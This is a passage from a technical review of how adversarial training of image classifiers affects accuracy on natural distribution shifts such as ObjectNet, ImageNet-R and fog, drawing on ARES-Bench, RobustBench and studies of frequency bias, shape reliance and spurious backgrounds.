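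| Stylized-ImageNet | 23.9 | 25.2 | +1.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Mean | 37.6 | 30.7 | −6.9 | 9 of 11 |

Whether adversarial training raises or lowers accuracy depends much more on the test set than on the architecture. It nearly always lowered accuracy on photographs, renderings from odd viewpoints and corrupted images, and usually raised it on drawings and altered textures. Only ResNet-50 improved on ImageNet-A, which consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

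A mean over these seven sets therefore depends on how many sets of each kind the benchmark includes. ImageNet-A accounts for more than half of ConvNeXt-L's net loss, and it exaggerates differences between models that outperform ResNet-50. Over the other six sets, ConvNeXt-L's mean falls by only 3.5 points, from 37.0 to 33.5. Over only the drawings and restyled images, it rises by about four points.

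The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues say that starting from ImageNet-21K weights let them adversarially train larger models without a huge amount of computation. If ConvNeXt-L was one of those models, the fair baseline is the ordinary ConvNeXt-L with the same pre-training. That model averages 45.8, which makes the loss 15 points instead of seven.

### Across adversarially trained models

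Among the 12 models that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained, adversarial and natural robustness rise together. ResNet-50 scores lowest on both, with 34.1% under AutoAttack and 30.2 on the published average for natural robustness, and Swin-L scores highest, with 62.3% and 44.7. The pattern is just as clear when the seven-shift mean replaces the published average.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Mean over seven shifts |
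|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 34.1% | 15.7 |
| Wide-ResNet50 | 70.1% | 39.3% | 17.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 70.4% | 42.2% | 18.2 |
| ViT-S | 70.2% | 43.7% | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 46.7% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 49.7% | 25.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.1% | 54.3% | 27.0 |
| Swin-S | 75.8% | 55.6% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1% | 56.8% | 29.0 |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 57.3% | 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 60.1% | 30.7 |
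| Swin-L | 78.7% | 62.3% | 31.0 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. Clean accuracy orders the models almost identically, though, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with each of the other columns. The partial correlation estimates what is left of the link between $a$ and $n$ when clean accuracy is held fixed:

$$r_{an\cdot c}=\frac{r_{an}-r_{ac}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{nc}^2)}}\approx 0.49$$

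With 12 models, the partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. Resistance to attacks may still add information about robustness to natural shifts, but there are too few models here, and their three scores are too closely correlated, to tell.

Comparing models that share an architecture is a cleaner check. ARES-Bench includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one from Liu and colleagues and two from other groups. Their AutoAttack scores are 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9%, and their seven-shift means, in the same order, are 15.0, 15.7 and 14.8. The six-point difference in robust accuracy had no visible effect on the shift means. The steady rise down the table probably comes from better architectures and training recipes, which improve all three scores.

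### At equal clean accuracy

An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-152 but scores much higher on the seven shifts (30.7 against 21.5). In other pairs with similar clean accuracy, the adversarially trained model also scores higher on the shifts.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | ObjectNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-R | Mean over seven shifts |
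|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary | 72.2% | 13.4% | 9.6% | 27.6% | 12.0 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 72.4% | 13.0% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 20.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 35.4% | 17.1 |
| Swin-S, adversarial | 75.8% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 52.5% | 26.4 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.2% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 40.5% | 21.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 17.7% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 30.7 |

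In each pair, the adversarially trained model has the higher mean and does much better on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but slightly worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. The ordinary ResNet-152 is a better choice than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L for recognising a school bus from behind, even though the ResNet's mean is nine points lower.

### Why all three results are true

Adversarial training makes ConvNeXt-L worse on distribution shifts, but the most attack-resistant models do best on them, and an adversarially trained model does better than an ordinary one with the same clean accuracy. These results are compatible because each comes from a different comparison.

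Replacing the ordinary ResNet-152 with an ordinary ConvNeXt-L, which changes both the architecture and the ordinary training, raises clean accuracy by 6.1 points and the seven-shift mean by 16.1. Adversarially training the ConvNeXt-L then lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and the mean by 6.9. The changes in clean accuracy nearly cancel, but the mean is still 9.2 points higher than the ResNet-152's. That advantage comes from the architecture and ordinary training, because adversarial training lowered the mean.

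The slope formula also explains the other apparent conflict. Within the adversarially trained group, Swin-L has 28.2 points higher robust accuracy than ResNet-50 and 12.6 points higher clean accuracy, so $\delta$ is positive. When ConvNeXt-L is switched from ordinary to adversarial training, robust accuracy rises but clean accuracy falls, so $\delta$ is negative. The same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ could therefore produce an upward slope in the first comparison and a downward slope in the second.

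Each comparison supports a different decision. A developer who has settled on ConvNeXt-L and wants to know how adversarial training will affect it needs to compare that architecture with and without the training. The loss of clean accuracy is part of the effect, so adjusting for it would hide a real drawback. Someone choosing from a leaderboard of adversarially trained models can expect the top model to handle shifts relatively well too, but has no reason to think that more adversarial training would improve it further. Someone choosing between two finished models with equal clean accuracy can't assume that the adversarially trained one is worse on shifts. But that comparison doesn't show that adversarial training helped, because the models also differ in design, size and training recipe.

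Which of these patterns a benchmark can show depends on the models it includes. Almost all the models on RobustBench's attack leaderboards were built to resist attacks. If the leaderboards also included ObjectNet scores, readers would probably see the two kinds of robustness rise together, and might wrongly conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to natural shifts.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

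Liu and colleagues conclude that there is "an inherent tradeoff between adversarial and natural robustness for the same model architecture". If the tradeoff were inherent, no way of training an architecture could improve one kind of robustness without reducing the other. They mostly tested one method at one perturbation budget, so their results can show a tradeoff for that method but not for every method.

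They acknowledge two exceptions in their own results. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy across the seven shifts from 17.8 to 20.9 for ViT-S and from 19.9 to 25.2 for ViT-B. Both models still lost accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V, so the improvement comes mainly from drawings and altered textures.

The exceptions may also be due more to the baselines than to the architecture. The ordinary ViT-B in ARES-Bench has a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which tested 326 classifiers, lists a ViT-B/16 trained on the same ImageNet images at 81%. Liu and colleagues took most of their ordinary models from other developers, so a weak training recipe may have lowered the ordinary ViT-B's accuracy. Part of the apparent gain from adversarial training could then come from the better recipe used alongside it.

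The same weakness affects architectures that seem to support the trade-off. Wide-ResNet50 lost 9.3 points on the seven shifts, the most of the 11 architectures, while ResNet-152 lost only 0.7. But the ordinary Wide-ResNet50 has a clean accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary ResNet-152, which suggests it had an unusually good training recipe. Without ordinary and adversarially trained versions that share a recipe, it's hard to say how much of either loss adversarial training caused.

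The published average for natural robustness makes the loss from adversarial training look larger for some models, because it includes three sets of ordinary photographs. ResNet-50's average falls by 3.9 points after adversarial training, and about three quarters of that drop comes from those three sets. Its average on the seven shifts alone falls by 1.4 points. For ConvNeXt-L, the two averages fall by similar amounts (6.6 and 6.9 points).

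Across all 11 architectures, the seven-shift mean falls by an average of three points. That is a real loss for most of the models tested, but "typical" describes it better than "inherent". Liu and colleagues come close to saying this when they call achieving both kinds of robustness together an open problem.

### How much lower clean accuracy explains

ARES-Bench also doesn't adjust for clean accuracy, unlike Taori and colleagues' effective robustness. *VanillaBench* gives an idea of how much this could matter. It measures the difference in clean accuracy between each adversarially trained model on RobustBench and an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one where no published figure exists.

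| Dataset and attack budget | Mean gap in clean accuracy | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |

The ImageNet figure is the most trustworthy because all 30 models have an exact match. The median gap there is 7.7 points, and individual gaps range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. For architectures in a standard library of ImageNet models, *VanillaBench* uses accuracies from the original training recipes, and baselines trained with improved recipes would widen the gap.

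A loss of 8.5 points in clean accuracy is large enough to account for much of the drop in scores on photographs. Among ARES-Bench models trained without adversarial training, ResNet-50 has 8.4 points less clean accuracy than ConvNeXt-L and scores 9.2 points lower on ObjectNet. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's ObjectNet score by 9.4 points, but an ordinary ResNet-152 with the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores only 2.3 points higher than it. Roughly seven of the 9.4 points are therefore what one would expect from the lower clean accuracy.

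This weakens the case that resisting attacks damages a separate ability to cope with new viewpoints, though the loss still matters because the model gets fewer photographs right. The gap has also changed over time. According to *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to about 77% for those from 2024. A plot that mixes old and new entries would show clean accuracy, robust accuracy and probably accuracy on shifts all improving together.

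Moayeri and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using 20 adversarially trained models, which covered ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two norms, and five budgets per norm. They also included ordinary versions of both networks. To allow for lower clean accuracy, they divided each model's accuracy on a shifted set by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio stayed roughly constant for ImageNet-C but fell for ObjectNet. They concluded that when backgrounds and viewpoints change, adversarial training reduces accuracy by more than the drop on ImageNet explains.

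Because only the training varies, this is good evidence of the total effect of adversarial training, but the ratio is a poor way to remove the effect of clean accuracy. Among ordinarily trained models in ARES-Bench, the ObjectNet score is 32% of clean accuracy for ConvNeXt-L, 24% for ResNet-50 and 19% for VGG19. Less accurate models have lower ratios even without adversarial training. Some of the fall that Moayeri and colleagues found is therefore expected, and comparing their models with ordinary ones of equal clean accuracy would show whether lower clean accuracy explains all of it.

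### A pool of 326 models

In the largest joint comparison, Hesse and colleagues tested each of their 326 classifiers against attacks and on ImageNet-C and five other shifted test sets. They found no statistically significant overall correlation between resistance to attacks and robustness to corruptions or to the other shifts, and they present this as contrary to Liu and colleagues' results.

The two studies measured different things. Hesse and colleagues divide every robustness score by clean accuracy, and their five shifted sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet, a set of edge drawings and a set of silhouettes. None of the five consists of ordinary photographs. Three of them are also in ARES-Bench, where they are the sets on which adversarial training usually helped. A benchmark without ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V would miss most of the harm from adversarial training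 that Liu and colleagues found.

Hesse and colleagues also compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. The comparison uses averages, and its three robustness scores are fractions of clean accuracy.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
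| Robustness to the five other shifts | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Neither of the last two changes is statistically significant. On the five shifts, adversarial training slightly raises the share of clean accuracy that survives, but it also lowers clean accuracy, so the proportion of images classified correctly falls from about 49% to about 47%. Whether adversarial training looks helpful on these sets therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

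The correlation also changes with the kind of model. CNNs that resisted attacks better tended to be less robust to corruptions and other shifts, while Transformers that resisted attacks better tended to be more robust to them. The negative correlation appeared only in CNNs trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard set of 1,000 categories, and not in those trained on ImageNet-21K. When Hesse and colleagues repeated earlier studies' analyses on smaller pools of models, similar to those the studies had used, they recovered most of the earlier findings. They attribute the conflicting results to small pools and recommend testing as many models as possible.

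A larger pool doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which models to include. Hesse and colleagues' comparison of training recipes includes 57 models trained with one of three versions of a modern recipe, without adversarial training. On average, these models kept 32% to 47% of their clean accuracy under attack, but only 4% to 6% on corrupted images. This means they classified at most about 5% of corrupted images correctly on average, compared with 21% for AlexNet on RobustBench. A gap this large suggests a measurement fault, perhaps in how the images were prepared. Whatever the cause, these models make up more than a sixth of the pool, and because they score high under attack and very low on corruptions, they would lower the overall correlation.

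## Why adversarial training helps with some shifts and hurts with others

In ARES-Bench, adversarial training mostly raised accuracy on drawings and altered textures, and lowered it on photographs and on renderings from odd viewpoints. A general loss of ability would have lowered accuracy on all of these, so the split suggests that adversarial training changes which parts of a picture a network relies on. Researchers have looked for that change in how networks use fine detail, outlines and backgrounds.

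### Coarse and fine detail

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different widths. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large areas of light and dark, such as the side of a school bus against a road. Narrow, high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as lettering, the texture of tarmac and camera noise. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, which blurs the image.

Ordinary networks can learn from either coarse patterns or fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures. A network scored above 30% when only blobs of colour were left, and above 50% when only fine detail was left, so faint that people could barely see it. Because fine detail helps networks classify images, ordinary training doesn't teach them to ignore it, even though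 an attacker can change it with very little noise.

Liu and colleagues measured how much fine detail each model needs. They filtered each picture heavily, then let in higher frequencies step by step until the model classified it correctly. The model's frequency bias is the average of these cutoffs:

$$f_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

Here $f_c(x_i)$ is a filter bandwidth at which the model gets image $x_i$ right, and $N'$ is the number of images it gets right without a filter. A lower value means the model needs less fine detail. The last column repeats the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version under AutoAttack at 4/255.

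| Architecture | Frequency bias, ordinary | Frequency bias, adversarial | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 42.2% |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 49.6% |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 | 62.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the average bandwidth for every architecture tested. Some of the drop may come from which images are counted, because each model's average covers only the images it classifies correctly, and an adversarially trained model classifies fewer correctly. If it loses the images that need the most detail, its average falls even if nothing else has changed. But for ResNet-50, this would explain the whole drop only if the lost images needed a bandwidth of about 95, three times the average, so a real change in what the network uses is more likely.

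Relying on coarse structure doesn't by itself make a network robust. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 needs less fine detail than XCiT-L but is 15 points less robust, and Swin-L without adversarial training has the same frequency bias as an adversarially trained ResNet-101. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing networks biased towards low frequencies with networks whose training was guided by brain data. The low-frequency bias changed which frequencies the networks relied on much more than the brain data did, but it made them only modestly more resistant to attacks.

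Yin and colleagues' analysis of adversarial noise helps explain this. The noise that fools an ordinary network has more high-frequency content than natural images do, but the noise that fools an adversarially trained one is mostly low-frequency. An attacker who can't use fine detail can look for coarse changes that cause errors instead. This is also why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, has failed as a defence.

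### Fog

If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, it should help against corruptions that damage fine detail and help less against those that damage coarse structure. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding waves of different frequencies, one at a time and at the same strength, to 1,000 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. When they added noise from a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

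They then sorted the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, by the share of each change that is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of image $X$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Random noise scores high. Fog and reduced contrast score low, since both change brightness over large areas. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over five strengths. The last column is for a network that had no adversarial training but saw every picture through a low-pass filter.

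| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filtered network is good evidence for the frequency explanation because it also improved on blur, noise and pixelation and got worse on contrast and fog, without any training on adversarial examples.

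Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the scoring rule. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the mean corruption error, which is measured relative to the ordinary network, from 100 to 108. Fog contributed a lot to that increase because the adversarially trained network's error rate on foggy images was 27%, 2.7 times the ordinary network's 10%.

In a more extreme example from the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The other columns come from the leaderboard.

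| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Heaviest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 87.0% | 49.3% | 38.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20, adversarial | 85.3% | 53.4% | 22.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% | 31.1% |

The first and last models have the same architecture. Their accuracies differ by 5 points on clean images and 43 points in fog, so lower clean accuracy can explain only a small part of the loss in fog. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training still helps on average across all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

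Yin and colleagues themselves found a clear failure of the frequency explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as they had hoped, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a natural image's content, but can't ignore low frequencies without losing the object. Fog also differs from random noise in ways that its mix of frequencies doesn't capture, such as reducing the contrast of whatever is behind it.

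The CIFAR-10 results don't fully hold for larger images either. In ARES-Bench, 10 of 11 architectures did worse on ImageNet-C after adversarial training. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments didn't include an adversarially trained network, so they can't explain the difference. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the dataset and architecture, as well as the training method, affect which frequencies a model is most sensitive to.

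A network can become more accurate on noisy images without becoming less accurate on foggy ones. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its changes to brightness and contrast to keep the test fair. It raised accuracy in fog to 94.6% and improved on the ordinary network for every corruption except pixelation. AutoAugment isn't a defence against attacks, so this result shows only that one network can handle many corruptions at once.

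### Outlines

Liu and colleagues argue that the coarse structure in low frequencies usually contains an object's outline, so adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. This fits the gains on drawings, paintings and restyled photographs, which keep the outline but lose the original texture. A pencil drawing of a school bus, for example, has no paint or tarmac but still shows the long box, the row of windows and the wheels.

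The same reasoning explains why the gains don't extend to new viewpoints or unusual objects. From behind, the bus's outline is a tall rectangle with no row of side windows, so a network that has learned the side view more thoroughly has no advantage. A chair shaped like a hand also has little of a typical chair's outline. Liu and colleagues conclude that shape-based features generalise poorly to new viewpoints and uncommon objects.

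Low frequency and shape aren't the same, though. The thin lines of a sketch are fine detail, and a strong low-pass filter would erase them, so a network that needed only coarse structure might do badly on sketches. The filter test shows that adversarially trained networks need less detail in photographs, but it doesn't show that they use outlines instead.

A more direct test of reliance on shape uses pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counts how often a model names the object that matches the outline. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports such a test for an adversarially trained network and for networks whose training imitates the development of human vision. The adversarially trained network chose the outline less often than the other networks and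 scored well below the human range. The comparison used only one trained copy of each network, but it suggests that adversarial training, even if it increases reliance on shape, leaves a network relying on shape much less than people do.

The researchers also examined which images each network represented as similar. The adversarially trained network and an ordinary network both grouped images mainly by scene, while the developmental networks grouped them by object shape.

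### Backgrounds

Scenes matter because photographs of the same kind of object often share a background. Most photographs of waterbirds show water behind them, so water is a useful clue to the category, but it fails for a duck on a lawn. Researchers call this kind of clue a spurious feature. A core feature, such as the shape of the bird's bill, determines the category wherever the bird is.

Moayeri and colleagues explain why adversarial training might increase reliance on spurious features. They consider a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ by multiplying each feature in $X$ by a weight in $\theta$ and adding up the results. For an attacker who may change the features by $\delta$, the worst squared error is

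$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The attack adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the ordinary error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $q$-norm.

Suppose the bill and the water always have the same value in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the bill and 0 on the water then makes the same predictions on that data as a model that puts 0.5 on each. Against an attacker limited by straight-line distance ($p=2$), the relevant norm of the weights is also $q=2$. This norm is 1 for the first model and about 0.71 for the second, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the water.

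When the limit applies to each feature separately ($p=\infty$), the attacker can change both features by the full amount at once. The relevant norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so spreading the weight brings no benefit. But if the water feature had values three times as large, a weight of one third on water alone would give the same predictions with a norm of one third. Training would then favour the background. Moayeri and colleagues therefore predict that $\ell_2$ training generally increases reliance on spurious features, and that $\ell_\infty$ training does so only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

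They tested the prediction on the same 20 adversarially trained ResNets that they had run on ObjectNet. One test used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes with the objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. The new backgrounds come from other pictures of the same class in one version and from random classes in the other. The background gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the two versions, measures how much a model depends on a matching background.

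The accuracy gap between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten models adversarially trained under the $\ell_2$ norm, but in only five of the ten trained under $\ell_\infty$. A ResNet-50 trained at the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background no longer matched, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

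The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds have the expected background, while half do in the test set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's learned features and retrained only its last layer. The accuracy gap between expected and unexpected backgrounds was larger for all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models than for the ordinary network.

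The evidence for $\ell_2$ training is strong, and the team found the same pattern in other CNN architectures. For $\ell_\infty$ training, five or six models out of ten is about what chance would produce if the training had no effect, although the gaps generally grew with the perturbation budget. Some $\ell_\infty$ models depended on the background less than the ordinary network, which the theory doesn't explain. The uncertainty about $\ell_\infty$ training matters for ARES-Bench because Liu and colleagues trained all their own models under $\ell_\infty$. Reliance on backgrounds may have contributed to those models' losses on ObjectNet, but Moayeri and colleagues' results don't establish that it did.

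Moayeri and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, by adding noise to either the object or its surroundings and comparing the losses in accuracy. On a task with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, only $\ell_2$ training did so consistently. They suspect that backgrounds are less informative with 1,000 classes because many classes share the same kind of scene, so a small perturbation is enough to make a background suggest the wrong class.

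Another experiment shows how a spurious feature can raise an adversarial score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five of the categories were usually slightly red and the other five slightly green, then trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. When the test images kept the tint, networks trained on images whose tint matched the category more often were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. Adversarial benchmarks normally use test photographs that resemble the training photographs, with ducks still on water, so a network can score higher by using the background.

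A change of four colour steps can overwhelm a fine texture but barely alters a broad expanse of grass or sky, so these findings suggest that adversarial training might shift a network's reliance from texture to both outlines and backgrounds. This would explain why the network does better on drawings, which remove texture, and worse on ObjectNet's photographs, which change backgrounds. Nobody has yet tested this by controlling the strength of texture and background separately in real photographs.

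### A model with two features

In a theoretical paper from January 2026, Wang and colleagues explain more precisely when perturbations increase reliance on spurious features. Their model has two categories, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and two features. The core feature always matches the category, while the spurious feature matches it in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples, for instance 95%.

Each feature has a bell-shaped distribution around a positive or negative mean, depending on which category it points to. Its separability, $m$, measures how far apart the two clusters are compared with their spread:

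$$m_n=\mu_n^{T}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

where $\mu_n$ is the mean of feature $n$ and $\Sigma_n$ its covariance. For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, this is just the mean squared. With $m_1=1$, the core feature's clusters are centred on 1 and −1, and a classifier that used only this feature would be right 84% of the time. With $m_2=4$, the spurious feature's clusters are centred on 2 and −2. It is the clearer signal, but it sometimes points the wrong way.

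The best linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight $\tau$. Its accuracy on a group of examples is

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac12\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{2\,(m_1+\tau^2m_2)}}\right)\right)$$

with a plus sign where the features agree and a minus sign where they conflict. The error function, erf, converts the distance from the decision boundary into a probability. With $\tau=0.5$, the classifier is right on about 98% of the examples where the features agree, such as ducks on water, and on about 24% where they conflict, such as ducks on lawns. At $\tau=0.25$, the figures are about 96% and 50%.

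Halving the weight thus lowers accuracy by two points in one group and raises it by 26 in the other. The difference would hardly show on an ordinary test set. If the features agree in 96% of the test images, the classifier that fails on most ducks on lawns scores slightly higher, at about 95.3% compared with 94.5%.

The training data determine the weight. For clean data, $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau=\tanh\left(\frac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{m_1\tau m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right)$$

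With these separabilities, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to about 96% agreement in training and a weight of 0.25 to about 89%.

Wang and colleagues study attacks by training a classifier on clean data and using it to compute perturbations. They then train a second classifier on the perturbed data and test it on clean examples, half of which have conflicting features. This is simpler than real adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step.

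Both kinds of perturbation can hurt when the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature and almost always agrees with the category. Perturbations under $\ell_\infty$ can help when the spurious correlation is only moderate and the perturbation budget is small, or when the core feature is more separable, even if the spurious correlation is strong.

Separability matters under an $\ell_\infty$ attack because the attack moves both features by the same amount. A shift of 0.1 moves a feature with a mean of 1 a tenth of the way to zero, but a feature with a mean of 2 only a twentieth of the way. The feature with the closer clusters loses more of its signal, so the second classifier tends to rely more on the other feature.

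Solving Wang and colleagues' equation for a shift of 0.1, 96% agreement in training, $m_1=1$ and $m_2=4$ gives a drop in accuracy on the conflicting examples from about 24% to 15%. If the separabilities are swapped, so that the core feature is the clearer one, accuracy rises from 93.8% to 94.1%. The possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit in this example because a classifier with a clear core feature was already making few mistakes.

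Real adversarial training on the same kind of data produced a similar pattern of gains and losses. But all the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two numbers per example. In a photograph, the core and spurious features overlap, and nobody can reliably measure how separable "bus shape" or "road" is, so the model can't predict whether adversarial training will help a particular network on ObjectNet.

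### Fine detail that misleads

In the explanations so far, fine detail helps a network classify ordinary photographs, but the network must give up using it to resist attacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) that fine detail also causes mistakes on unaltered photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted the images that only one network in each pair classified correctly.

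| $\ell_2$ training budget | Only the ordinary network right | Only the adversarially trained network right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 3.6% |

Adversarial training at a budget of 1 lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Only the ordinary network was correct on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained network was correct on another 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the second group "jammed" because they think fine detail interferes with the ordinary network's recognition of the object.

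Zhang and colleagues selected images that the ordinary network misclassified, so its score started at zero and could only rise. When they removed the high frequencies from these jammed images, the network got 31.8% of them right, but some recovery would happen even if fine detail had nothing to do with the original mistakes. Comparing two ordinary networks trained from different random starts would show how much of the disagreement comes from adversarial training.

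Filtering is not a remedy, because it corrected about 680 jammed images but made the ordinary network misclassify about 4,900 images that both networks had originally classified correctly.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fine detail is misleading by itself. They combined the fine detail (high frequencies) of a jammed image with the coarse picture (low frequencies) of an image that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the jammed image's wrong answer for only 0.17% of these hybrids. When they recombined a jammed image's own fine detail and coarse picture, the wrong answer returned 99.9% of the time. Fine detail therefore seems to mislead the network only when combined with the coarse picture from the same image.

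Small changes to an image can move it into or out of the jammed group. Cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the image to its original size removed 738 of the group's 2,140 images and added 873 others. The group also varies with the network. For two networks with different architectures, usually less than 15% of the images jammed for at least one were jammed for both. A fixed collection of jammed photographs would therefore have the same weakness as ImageNet-A.

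Zhang and colleagues' results add to the frequency explanation by showing that ignoring fine detail helps a network classify some photographs and hurts it on others in the same set. On ordinary ImageNet images, it hurts on more than twice as many images as it helps at a budget of 1, and on nearly five times as many at a budget of 3. A shift could change that balance. In a painting or a sketch, the fine detail consists of brushstrokes or pencil lines, which are less likely to indicate the right category, so a network that ignores some of it could classify more images correctly. Counting the images helped and hurt on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet would show whether this happens.

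## Benchmarks that combine both tests or renew them

A benchmark can combine attacks and natural shifts in two ways. ARES-Bench attacks ordinary photographs and separately counts correct answers on shifted images, using the same models for both. A tester can also attack the shifted images themselves, as if someone had tampered with a photograph of the school bus taken from behind. This measures

$$A_{\text{both}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\left[\ \min_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x})=y\big]\right]$$

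where $\mathcal{D}'$ is the distribution of shifted images.

The scores from a benchmark like ARES-Bench don't determine a model's accuracy on shifted images under attack. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of ordinary images under attack and 60% of shifted images without an attack. Its accuracy on shifted images under attack could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It can't be higher, because an image that the model misclassifies before the attack already counts as a failure.

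### Attacking shifted images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran this kind of test on 706 models built to resist attacks. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. (This is a different Li from the one behind LAION-C.)

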